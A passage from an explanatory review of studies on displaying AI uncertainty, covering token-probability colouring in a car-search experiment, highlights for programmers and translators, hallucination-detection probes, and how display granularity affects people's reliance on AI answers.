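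Trusting agreement in this way is risky, as it is when software turns agreement into a confidence value. One of the four questions was a riddle about which of three girls has an elder brother, and a reader who went with the majority would have got it wrong. The right answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues print begin by naming Keira, who is the oldest child in her family. Two of those eight then argue for Clarissa instead.

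In a larger experiment, *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people to read one, two or three AI passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. Contradictory passages did lower people's opinion of the AI's ability and raise their scores on questions about what they had read. Both effects were stronger with two passages than with three, so showing a second answer may be more useful than showing a long list.

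Longer lists need summarizing. Reif and colleagues built GROVE, an interface that merges many answers to one prompt into a single graph. The software splits each answer into words and links them in a chain. It then joins words from different chains if they match or have a similar meaning, unless their positions in their sentences differ too much. Shared words appear larger, and the paths split where the answers differ. Each answer keeps its own continuous line, because a reader who jumped between lines could assemble a sentence that the model never wrote. Readers can also see the original answers in a list.

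The graph makes repetition easy to see. When Reif and colleagues asked for a short biography of an invented historical figure, most of the characters in the answers were called Elara. In three online studies, they compared the graph with a plain list. Participants were 12 percentage points more accurate with the graph when judging which of two sets of answers was more varied. For questions about details, such as which name appeared most often, they were more accurate with the list, by about 6 points with one set of answers and by 10 points with two. Most participants liked the idea of having both.

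GROVE works best with short answers of similar structure, and its graph for a story about Seattle was unreadable. The participants acted as game designers who wanted variety, so the studies didn't test whether the graph helps people catch errors. Like colouring by token probability, the graph doesn't separate uncertainty about a fact from a choice among equally good words.

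## Red and green numbers in a car-search tool

Colouring by token probability should work better on numbers, because there are few ways to word a number. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, coloured the numbers in an AI search tool and found that people made far fewer wrong decisions on a question where the model tended to err. They first ran an experiment without colours, which compared the decisions of people using such a tool with those of people using an ordinary search engine.

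### Faster decisions and an unnoticed error

The researchers recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants imagined running a delivery service in a city and made five choices, each between two SUVs. The better car had more cargo space for its length, measured with all the rear seats folded down. One group used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing, which returned links, and the other used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences.

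The first four questions were easy for the model. The fifth involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the seats up. Autoblog's *2020 Toyota 4Runner SR5 4dr 4x2* lists a luggage capacity of 47.2 cubic feet, a maximum of 89.7 and a length of 190.2 inches. The correct ratio of cargo space to length is 89.7/190.2, or 0.472, but the seats-up figure gives 47.2/190.2, or 0.248. This error would make the 4Runner wrongly lose to a car with a ratio between the two, such as 0.35.

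People using the AI tool took 1.6 minutes per question on average, while those using the search engine took 3.4. The AI group sent fewer queries (1.9 versus 2.5) but asked for more in each one. On the easy questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 95% and 92%. On the hard question, only 47% of the AI group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search group.

On the hard question, all 51 members of the AI group chose the car that the tool's answer favoured. They accepted all 27 wrong answers and all 24 right ones, so overreliance was 100% and underreliance was zero. Thirty members sent a single query, and 23 of them got a wrong answer from the tool. Ten sent two queries, and four of them got a wrong answer. The remaining 11 sent four or more, probably asking for one measurement at a time, and got only right answers.

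Whether someone got a right answer depended largely on how they phrased the question. Most of the 23 had pasted it from the instructions into the tool, while the seven who succeeded with one query had tended to use their own words. In an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) add that the wrong cargo figure was abnormally small for such a large car, yet nobody who saw it sent another query.

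Participants did not notice anything wrong. The two groups rated the reliability of their results almost the same, and the AI group enjoyed the task more (4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10).

### What people did when they saw red

In the second experiment, all 120 participants used an AI tool to compare three pairs of cars, with the hard question last. One group saw plain text. Another saw a red background on each measurement with a token probability of 50% or less and a green background on every other measurement. The third group saw only the red backgrounds. For a figure such as 47.2, the software used the probability of "47", and for a ratio such as 0.248, it used the probability of "248".

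| Measure | No colour | Red and green | Red only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the hard question | 26% | 58% | 53% |
| Queries per easy question | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Queries on the hard question | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Reliability rating (out of 5) | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Search experience rating (out of 5) | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

Both colour schemes more than doubled accuracy on the hard question. Red and green raised it by 32 percentage points, but with about 40 people in each group, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 53 points. The results for the two schemes differed by roughly two people, so we can't tell whether the green helped. People who saw colours did little better than chance at choosing between the two cars, while those who didn't did much worse than chance because the tool usually pointed to the wrong car.

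The improvement came mostly from people who saw red numbers and asked again. Spatharioti and colleagues looked at participants whose first query covered both cars and both measurements. In the group without colours, 2 of 19 such participants made a meaningful follow-up query on the second question, where the tool was right, and 2 of 19 did so on the third, where it was wrong. In the two groups with colours, 5 of 24 did so on the second question (21%) and 15 of 31 on the third (48%).

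The colours therefore seem to have caused a lot of useful checking and a little that was unnecessary. But 16 of those 31 people asked nothing further on the hard question, although most of them were presumably shown a red number.

The ratings fell slightly with colours, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The differences in reliability with red only and in search experience with red and green came close. In their comments, people who saw colours complained more often that the tool gave no sources, which suggests that the colours made them think about whether they could check the answer.

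In a much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) did find that highlighting lowered trust. They showed 4,927 American adults AI answers on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Trust fell even when the highlighting marked high-confidence passages in green as well as doubtful ones in orange, and it fell further when only the doubtful passages were marked. People also spent less time on highlighted answers than on plain ones, whereas the car shoppers spent more time when they saw red. The difference probably lies in the task. Li and Aral asked people how much they trusted an answer, while the car shoppers had to make a choice and could ask again first.

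### Why the test suited the colours

Each highlight in the car tool marked one number that a reader could look up. A red word in a long explanation is less useful, because the reader first has to work out which claim is in doubt. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, shading single words even made people more likely to agree with the AI. Spatharioti and colleagues adapted their colours from a study of programmers, in which highlighting by token probability worked less well than highlighting the code that people were likely to edit.

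Token probabilities also work well for numbers. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) points out that a low probability can reflect doubt about which claim to make next, as well as about the fact or its wording. After the words "the cargo space of the 4Runner is", the model has already chosen the claim, and there are few other ways to write a figure in cubic feet. A low probability for "47" may well mean that "89" was also likely, and a shopper needs to know about that doubt.

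#### The cost of checking

A warning colour can only help if readers find it worthwhile to check. Roughly, a check pays off when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the marked text is wrong, d is the chance that a check reveals the error, L is the loss from acting on it and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a red number is wrong half the time, a check reveals four errors in five, and a wrong choice wastes 30 minutes. A check then saves 0.5 × 0.8 × 30 = 12 minutes on average. Another query takes much less than that, but reading a long technical report might take more, and a sensible reader would then ignore the red.

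In the car tool, c was one more query, and the researchers had made d almost as high as possible. Before every query except the first one on the hard question, they gave the model the true measurements, hidden from the participant, so anyone who asked again would almost certainly get the right figures. Without those measurements, someone who repeated the question word for word would have got the same error back, because the researchers had set the tool to give identical queries the same answer.

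Participants received a flat $5 with no bonus for accuracy, but many checked anyway, perhaps because checking was so easy. People with money at stake might check more. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of how consumers use companies' AI advisers, points out that links to sources also make checking easier, while an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge.

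#### Errors that came with a warning

The hidden measurements also made the colours unusually accurate. On the easy questions, the model could copy the right numbers from the text the researchers had supplied, so those numbers had a high probability and appeared in green. On the first query of the hard question, it had no such help and often produced a wrong number with a low probability. Red therefore meant "probably wrong" more reliably than an ordinary tool could guarantee.

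Red numbers were also rare before the hard question, so participants had little chance to get used to false alarms. A shopper who had checked ten red numbers and found them all correct would have less reason to check the eleventh.

This was a reasonable way to test whether people respond to a good warning, but it can't show how often a real tool would give one.

### If the wrong number had been green

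Suppose the model had given "47.2" a probability of 80%. The red-only group would have seen plain text and would probably have behaved like the group without colours, 26% of whom chose correctly. The red-and-green group would have seen the wrong number on a green background, which might have stopped even the few people who would otherwise have checked it.

The experiment's results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Let q be the share of errors that turn red, and g the accuracy of people who see a green error. Then

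accuracy with colours = 58% × q + g × (1 − q)

If people treat green like plain text, g is 26%. In the worst case, everyone who sees a green error chooses the wrong car, and g is zero.

| Share of errors shown in red | Accuracy if green works like plain text | Accuracy in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58% | 58% |
| 80% | 52% | 46% |
| 50% | 42% | 29% |
| 0% | 26% | 0% |

In the worst case, the colours do more harm than good when fewer than about 45% of errors are coloured red (26/58). The real effect is probably between the two columns, but the experiment had too few green errors to show where.

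Confident errors of this kind are common. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked small open-weight models each trivia question six times and kept the questions a model always answered correctly. They then changed the surrounding prompt and collected the cases where the same model answered wrongly. The models made between 9% and 43% of these errors with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. The 4Runner error looks similar, since GPT-3.5 could give the right answer when people phrased the question differently.

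About a fifth of the errors made by the base version of Mistral, one of the models, had a probability of 50% or more, so the car tool would have shown nearly all of these in green. In the version trained to follow instructions, about a fifth of the errors had a probability of 90% or more, so raising the threshold from 50% to 90% would still leave many of them green.

A reader who rephrases a question is also more likely to get the same wrong answer if the model was confident the first time. When Simhi and colleagues compared the base Mistral model's errors under different prompts on one set of questions, its confident errors overlapped by 41%, compared with 14% for random selections of its errors.

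Numbers may tend to be green anyway. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found that tokens containing digits had higher average certainty than ordinary words in every model tested. Also, once the model has written 47.2 and 190.2, it may give "248" a high probability because the division is correct, even though the cargo figure is wrong. A reader who looks only at the ratio would then see green.

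People are bad at noticing when an AI's stated confidence is too high. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked participants to name the city in a photo, with suggestions from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Participants followed 28% of its wrong suggestions when its average stated confidence was also 70%, and 41% when it was 80%. Only 11 of the 42 people in the 80% group realised that the AI was overconfident.

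People can learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence with practice and feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), participants judged whether an AI was right from its stated confidence alone, and found out immediately whether they had judged correctly. With an overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten of 50 rounds but only 19% in the last ten. They improved because they saw a percentage and learned to require a higher one. A two-colour display shows probabilities of 55% and 99% in the same green, so users can't set a higher threshold. A shopper may also never find out that a cargo figure was wrong.

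### One hard question and an old model

Spatharioti and colleagues found in pilot tests that schemes with more than two colours were less effective, although they would give readers finer information. The auditing tool by Lucas and colleagues uses five colours, from dark green for probabilities of at least 80% to red for those below 20%. A number with a probability of 45% would be red in the car tool but yellow in the auditing tool. Professional auditors may have time to learn such a scale, while shoppers probably only want to know whether to check a number.

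All the evidence for the colours comes from a single hard question, which involved a typical error about one car. A different error might be easier to notice without colours or harder to correct with them. The researchers also switched from GPT-3.5 to the older GPT-3 for the second experiment, because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for GPT-3.5 at the time. The two experiments are therefore not directly comparable, and comparing the 58% accuracy with colours to the 93% with ordinary search doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy the colours recovered.

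The first experiment also casts doubt on a simpler remedy, telling the model to "show its work". The tool already had that instruction, and all 27 people who got a wrong answer on the hard question still accepted it. While designing the study, the researchers had noticed that the instruction made inconsistencies easier to spot and helped people learn the normal range of values. It also needs no token probabilities, so it could in principle expose a confident error.

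Microsoft's *Uncertainty highlighting*, a page of guidance for designers, presents the car tool as an example of how to make a system's limits clear. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the people who will use the system.

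## Highlighted words in code completions and translations

Spatharioti and colleagues took the colours for their car-search tool from an earlier experiment on programmers. AI code-completion tools suggest whole blocks of code, and a suggestion can look right but contain a bug. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether highlights help programmers find such bugs, and compared two ways of choosing what to highlight.

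The 30 participants worked for a large American technology company and had experience with the programming language Python. Sixteen had never used an AI code-completion tool. Each did three short exercises from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, with up to ten minutes for each. For each one, they started from a flawed solution by OpenAI's Codex model and could run tests on their code at any time.

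Each participant worked once without highlights, once with highlights on tokens with a probability below 0.694, and once with highlights from an "edit model". To build the edit model, the researchers had asked nine other programmers to correct the same Codex solutions, with six people working on each. The edit model highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.694 so that both methods would highlight about the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters.

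| Average result | No highlights | Token probability | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per exercise | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Same tokens left unchanged by people who saw no highlights | – | 76.8% | 53.5% |
| Usefulness of highlights (out of 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

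Participants were significantly faster with the edit model than with token probabilities. They were also faster than with plain code, but that difference was only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Participants ran out of time in 70% of the exercises with plain code or token probabilities, compared with 44% with the edit model. The true difference in speed is therefore probably larger, and the low scores partly reflect unfinished work.

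The last two percentage rows separate the effect of the highlight from that of the token under it. Programmers who saw no highlights already changed almost half of the tokens that the edit model would have marked, and the edit model's highlights raised this share by 18 percentage points. Highlights based on token probability raised it by only 3 points, so programmers did not just edit whatever was highlighted. One participant remembered a highlight on every second or third line and had ignored them all as noise.

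### Choice of wording and risk of error

One exercise was to write a function that decides whether a number has no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. Codex's solution was logically sound, but its syntax looked like that of Ruby, which closes each block of code with the keyword "end". Python has no such keyword, so the program could not run. The token-probability display did not highlight this error, presumably because "end" is by far the most likely word after a loop in code that already looks like Ruby. It did highlight "def", the correct Python keyword for starting a function.

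New variable names have the opposite problem. A program works equally well whether it calls a running total "count", "total" or "n", so each name gets a low probability even if the model gives almost no weight to doing anything else at that point. In simplified form,

token probability = P(meaning) × P(wording, given that meaning)

Suppose the model gives a 95% probability to storing a count and splits it evenly among four names. Each name then has a probability of 0.95 × 0.25, or about 0.24, so the display highlights it although nothing is wrong. A mistaken "end" might have a probability of 0.97 × 1 and stay plain. The reader sees only the product and can't tell which factor made it small. For the car measurements, the second factor was close to 1, which helps to explain why colours worked better there. Even the first factor shows only how likely the model was to express a meaning, not whether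 that meaning is right.

OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models, once had an option to colour each token by its probability. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* used it to look up the height of Mount Bartle Frere in Australia. A 2016 survey measured 1,611 metres, but some government websites still give the older figure of 1,622. In this case, the token probabilities did reflect conflicting information about a fact. After "1,", an instruction-following version of GPT-3.5 gave "611" a probability of 75.29% and "622" 23.68%.

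However, an irrelevant sentence could reverse such a split. GPT-4o normally gave the outdated "622" a probability of 0.7%, but this rose to 67.9% when the prompt began by mentioning a bank balance of $1,622. A threshold of 69.4% would just have caught the error, but the car-search tool, with its 50% threshold, would have shown it in green.

OpenAI announced that this version of the Playground would leave the menu in January 2025, and Zero To Mastery's *Word Guessing Machines?*, an online course lesson, says that the option to show probabilities has gone. Programmers could still request probabilities in code. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide it has since archived, explains how to get up to five alternatives for each token. Lucas and colleagues expect the token colours in their auditing tool to show non-specialists immediately when a model is "guessing". The programming experiment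 is a reason to doubt this, because a guess at a name would look the same as a guess at a fact. Lucas and colleagues also plan to compare low-probability tokens with claims that retrieved documents don't support, which could help to distinguish the two kinds of guess.

### What programmers asked for

After the exercises, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed participants other designs. Almost all of them disliked exact percentages, which they found hard to interpret and had no time to study. Several preferred shading of varying strength, because it would show them where to look first in a long program, but they wanted it used sparingly. One participant did not want to see "a sea of color" and would assume that unshaded code was fine.

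Participants also wanted to know why the tool had marked something and whether to delete it, replace it or add to it. Some asked for a slider to set the threshold. Nobody measured whether the designs participants preferred led to better code.

It is risky to assume that unhighlighted code is correct, because a highlight can't mark code that is missing. In another exercise, to write numbers in base 7, Codex's solution added an unwanted "0" to every result. The edit model highlighted only this "0". Deleting it made the program pass all the tests, but the program still failed in one special case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people who saw the edit model's highlights submitted the program in this state, as did three of the ten who saw highlights based on token probabilities and two of the eleven who saw no highlights. They took an average of 6.84 minutes with the edit model,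 9.05 with token probabilities and 7.53 with no highlights. Those with the edit model may have stopped looking once they had dealt with the only highlight, but there were far too few people to show this.

### Predicting edits in new code

The edit model had an unusual advantage because people had already fixed the same three programs. It shows what a nearly perfect signal could do, but no tool could provide such a signal for code that nobody has yet corrected. Microsoft still uses it as an example of good practice in *Visual uncertainty highlighting*, a page of guidance for designers.

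Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a general edit model on the corrections that users of code-completion tools make every day. They acknowledge the main weakness of this idea, that people don't correct mistakes they haven't noticed, and it could be a serious one. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements about how code behaves. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with about equal confidence in both cases. A model trained on their corrections would presumably miss many of the same errors.

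Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, used AI repairs instead of human corrections to identify wrong lines in generated code. GPT-4o and a smaller open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote programs for almost 1,800 tasks. When a program failed its tests, stronger AI models tried to repair it. The researchers kept the smallest repair that passed and counted every line it changed as wrong. They then compared several ways of predicting the wrong lines.

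They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong line as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Token probability reached only 0.61 for GPT-4o's code and 0.55 for Qwen's. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read the numbers inside a language model as it processes text, reached 0.76 to 0.83. GPT-4o's internal numbers are not public, so the probe for its code read those of a small Qwen model that had been given the same code.

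Much of this advantage disappeared when probes trained only on other kinds of tasks were tested on tasks from real software projects, where they scored between 0.57 and 0.66. Comparing each program with five other versions by the same model scored higher on these tasks, at 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for Qwen, but the model has to write the five extra versions.

Code can be run, so it offers evidence that ordinary text does not. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) combines token probabilities with checks on whether the model is consistent in its outline of the algorithm and in how its programs behave when run. Averaged over five models, this method had an AUC of 0.776, compared with 0.696 for the best method designed for ordinary text. It estimates whether a whole program works, so a designer who wants to colour a particular line would still need a way to locate the error.

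### Highlights for professional translators

Highlights were more useful to programmers when they were based on a better signal. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found a less encouraging result among professional translators correcting machine translations. The study involved 42 translators, 24 of whom did the main editing task, 12 into Italian and 12 into Dutch. The source texts were English medical abstracts and social media posts.

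In each language, three translators worked without highlights, and three worked with each of three kinds of highlights. The first kind marked words that at least two of three other professionals had changed in the same translation. The second kind came from XCOMET, software trained on errors that people had marked. For the third, the researchers ran the translation model ten times with random parts of it switched off, and highlighted words whose logprobs varied a lot. They also planted 13 serious errors, for example by removing a "no" so that a medical study appeared to have found significant differences.

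| Highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left (Italian) | Major errors left (Dutch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| From human editors | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| From XCOMET | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| From varying logprobs | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |

The last two columns give averages per translator for a sample of the text in which other professionals had marked the errors. The unedited sample contained 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch.

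All three kinds of highlights increased the share of planted errors that translators corrected, by 16 to 19 percentage points. The human highlights did no better than the automatic ones. The third method highlighted every planted error in both languages, and the translators still left 40% of them uncorrected. In the sentence with the missing "no", they did worse with this method (33% corrected) than without highlights (50%).

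The gain is uncertain, since only six translators worked with each kind. Part of it comes from one passage with two wrong acronyms, which nobody without highlights corrected. Without that passage, the gain falls to between 10 and 15 points. Translators with human highlights corrected one of these acronyms 58% of the time, even though it had no highlight in either language. They may have been more careful to begin with, or highlights elsewhere may have made them more alert.

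Results for major errors overall differ by language. Italian translators with human highlights left the fewest, while those with either kind of automatic highlight left more than those with none. In Dutch, the group with human highlights left the most. One careless or unusually thorough person can change the average of a group of three, so we can't tell from these columns which method is best.

Italian translators edited more with highlights, changing 12% to 16% of the text instead of 5%, while Dutch translators edited less, changing 9% to 11% instead of 14%. Sarti and colleagues suggest this reflects cultural differences in how people respond to highlights. The groups were small, so other differences between them could also explain some of it.

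No kind of highlight consistently made translators faster. Of the translators who had highlights, two-thirds were slower on medical texts than when they later worked without them, and two-thirds were faster on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues think this is because translators often have to check highlighted medical terms, which is slow, but can quickly fix an awkward phrase in a post.

Most translators said the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, despite the result for planted errors. Some found them distracting because they "often weren't actual mistakes". Only one of the six who saw human highlights found they made the work faster and easier.

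#### Whether a better signal is enough

Sarti and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy may not be what makes highlights useful to translators. The programming experiment seems to contradict this, but programming differs from translation in two ways that probably matter.

A program that fails its tests is clearly wrong, but two good translators may disagree about whether a phrase needs changing. Programmers changed about 65% of the tokens that the edit model highlighted. Italian translators changed only 37% of the characters under human highlights, and Dutch translators 26%. The difference in units exaggerates the gap, because the translation study counts a new word ending as a few changed characters, while the programming study counts it as a whole changed token. Still, even highlights based on professionals' choices often marked text that other professionals left unchanged.

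The second difference is that highlights can save more reading in code than in translations. Someone with a failing program needs to find the fault and may not have to study the rest. Professional translators are responsible for every sentence, so they also have to read the text that isn't highlighted. Some stopped paying attention to the highlights after noticing errors that weren't highlighted.

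Highlights on variable names and correct keywords did not help, so a better signal seems necessary. But readers must also have something useful to do when they see it.

### Detectors for invented names and dates

Most readers of chatbot answers need to know whether a name, date or citation is real, and they are neither programmers with tests nor professional editors. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented ones, often called hallucinations, while the model is still writing.

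The researchers first had language models write long, detailed answers about topics such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates, places and citations and searched the web to check each one. The researchers trained the probes to predict the results of these checks from the numbers inside the language model. Once trained, a probe needs no web search and adds almost no computation. An improved version also slightly adjusts the language model.

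| AUC for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 | Long factual answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the token probabilities (entropy) | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Improved probe | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Token probabilities did better on short answers, which is consistent with the car-search result. A trivia answer is a name or number in reply to a definite question, while a long answer involves many choices about what to mention and how to word it.

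The improved probe found 72% of the false items in long answers when the researchers allowed it to flag 10% of the true ones. Entropy found only 30% at the same rate of false alarms. Whether 72% is good enough depends on how many errors the text contains. Suppose an answer has 100 names and dates, 20 of them false. The probe flags about 14 of the false ones and 8 of the true ones, so about 64% of its flags are right. If only 5 are false, it flags 3 or 4 of them and 9 or 10 true ones, so only about 27% of its flags are right. As models make fewer mistakes, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms unless the detectors also improve.

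Many recent studies report a measure called F1, which reflects this problem. It combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of errors flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test for comparing detectors on different tasks, uses F1 instead of plain accuracy because most text is correct, and a detector could score well on accuracy by flagging nothing. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses F1. In the example above, the same probe has an F1 of 0.68 when 20 items are false and 0.40 when 5 are. A high F1 may therefore partly reflect a test with many errors, which makes scores from different tests hard to compare.

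Claude's verdicts, which Obeso and colleagues used for training and testing, contain errors too. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 items. In a separate test with planted mistakes, Claude caught 81% of them but also rejected 16% of the unchanged items. The researchers counted an item as false when the web search found too little information, so a probe may learn to flag real but obscure people and places.

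Probes of this kind also have trouble with false connections between real things. For example, an answer may credit one real judge with another's ruling, so neither name is invented. Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for practical use. When they made a model decline to answer whenever the probe flagged a problem, it made meaningfully fewer errors but also withheld about half of its correct answers. Colouring the text would leave those answers on the page, but their tests did not involve readers, so it isn't known whether people would check the coloured names.

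Unlike token probabilities, this method could be used with a commercial chatbot whose provider doesn't return logprobs. A probe trained on one model's answers worked almost as well on another's, usually losing no more than 0.04 in AUC, so a designer could feed the chatbot's text through an open-weight model and colour it there. This takes extra computation.

Other researchers are extending these detectors. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the simple probe with a small neural network and shows its scores as yellow highlights of varying strength. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) trains a small language model to list the false passages in answers about code, documents and the output of software tools, and to categorise each error. These categories could give readers some of the explanation the programmers had asked for.

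A designer still has to decide how much text to colour. In the phrase "born in 2002", perhaps only the final token, "02", is wrong, and Obeso and colleagues train their probes to find such tokens. But a reader who sees a coloured "02" needs to doubt the whole date. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) counted 13,277 false passages in RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers with marked errors. Only 10.5% were a single token long, and the median length was five tokens. A display that colours each token separately could easily leave part of a false phrase uncoloured. *Features as Rewards* (2026) addresses this with two probes. One groups neighbouring tokens into a single name or other item, and the other judges the item as a whole.

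## Doubt shown by word, by reasoning step and for the whole answer

Granularity is the size of the piece of text that gets one confidence value, such as a word, a reasoning step or the whole answer. A finer display gives readers more information about where an error might be, but it doesn't always help them reject wrong answers. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw shading on single words accepted more of the AI's answers, including more wrong ones, than people who saw no sign of uncertainty.

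None of the 192 participants worked in medicine, and almost all had a university degree. They answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether Benadryl contains more antihistamine than the nasal spray Rhinocort. Each question came with an answer that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Four of these answers were wrong, including the one to the Benadryl question, which was "no" although Benadryl is an antihistamine and Rhinocort is a steroid. Participants could open the AI's sources or search Google before they decided.

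The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays, all with the same text. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. Another saw words shaded red according to their token probabilities. A third saw a diagram that linked the answer's central claim to arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty score for each. The last group saw a bar with one score for the whole answer. The table gives estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between questions.

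| Result | No uncertainty | Words | Steps | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Accepted right answers | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| Gave the correct final answer | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (out of 5) | 3.58 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 3.50 |

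Only word shading significantly changed how often people agreed with the AI. It raised overreliance by about six percentage points and lowered underreliance by about as much. Because half the AI's answers were wrong, these effects cancelled out and accuracy stayed the same. If 90% of the answers had been right and people had behaved the same way, word shading would have raised the share of correct decisions from 79% to 84%, even though people would still have accepted more of the errors.

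The rise in agreement is barely significant. Villavicencio and colleagues chose their group sizes to detect a doubling of the odds of agreeing, but the odds rose by a factor of only 1.62. They also compared three displays with plain text on ten outcomes per question, making 30 comparisons. One or two of these would normally look significant at the 5% level by chance, and the rise in agreement could be one of them.

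The size of the harm is also unclear. When the researchers analysed each group separately, people accepted wrong answers 47.2% of the time when no uncertainty was shown and 58.3% of the time with word shading, a gap of 11 points instead of six.

### A diagram in place of a search

The step diagram did not clearly change how often people agreed with the AI, but people who saw it checked the AI's answers less. Clicks on the AI's sources fell from 0.557 to 0.318 per question, and web searches fell from 0.342 to 0.247. The paper calls these figures the share of questions on which people clicked or searched, but one margin of error for link clicks goes above 100%, so they may be average counts instead. People who saw the diagram also reported relying on the AI's answer more often (74.3% of the time, compared with 67.5%). These results all suggest that the diagram made people rely more on the AI,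 so they are harder to dismiss as chance than the rise in agreement.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram for "internal verification", comparing the arguments and scores instead of looking for outside evidence. One participant saw no need to check because the tool had summarized "all key information". But the same model had produced the answer, the arguments and the scores, so comparing them can't reveal a mistake that all three share.

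Checking less doesn't seem to have done much harm here, since people with the diagram accepted about as many wrong answers as people without it. In the separate analysis of each group, searches decreased mainly when the AI was right, from 26.5 to 14.8 per 100 questions. When it was wrong, they hardly changed (33.2 and 31.6). Clicks on the AI's sources fell sharply for wrong answers, from 85.1 to 36.6, but some of those links were broken or irrelevant.

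Checking also helped less than in the car-search tool, where one more query almost always produced the right figures. One person reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. Sometimes the evidence was already on the page, as when the AI wrongly claimed that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug spironolactone for acne, but listed a source titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". "Off-label" means that doctors prescribe a drug for a purpose the agency hasn't approved. A diagram that discourages searching could do more damage in a task where a quick search settles the matter.

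The diagram and the bar both lowered people's confidence in their own answers but didn't lead them to better answers. The lower confidence may still have been an improvement, because people who were shown no uncertainty rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5 but were right only about two-thirds of the time.

A display can also guide people's checking rather than replace it. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that picks out doubtful points in a long answer, ranks them, and explains how each might be wrong and how to check it. Eighteen people used both this tool and a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support, and had to make five checks with each. With the U-Lens tool, they made an average of 0.13 checks on text without errors, compared with 1.75 with the sentence labels, and finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their judgments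 were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 62.5%, but this difference could be due to chance. Because everyone had to make five checks, the experiment can't show whether people would check less if they could choose.

### Unmarked text that looks approved

One possible reason agreement rose with word shading is that readers take the unmarked words as approved. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, a study of warnings on news headlines, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argued that when fact-checkers label only some false headlines, people may assume that the others have passed a check.

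The assumption can be quite reasonable. Let t be the share of statements a reader expects to be true, and m the share of false statements the reader expects the warnings to catch. If true statements never get a warning, then

chance that an unmarked statement is true = t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − m))

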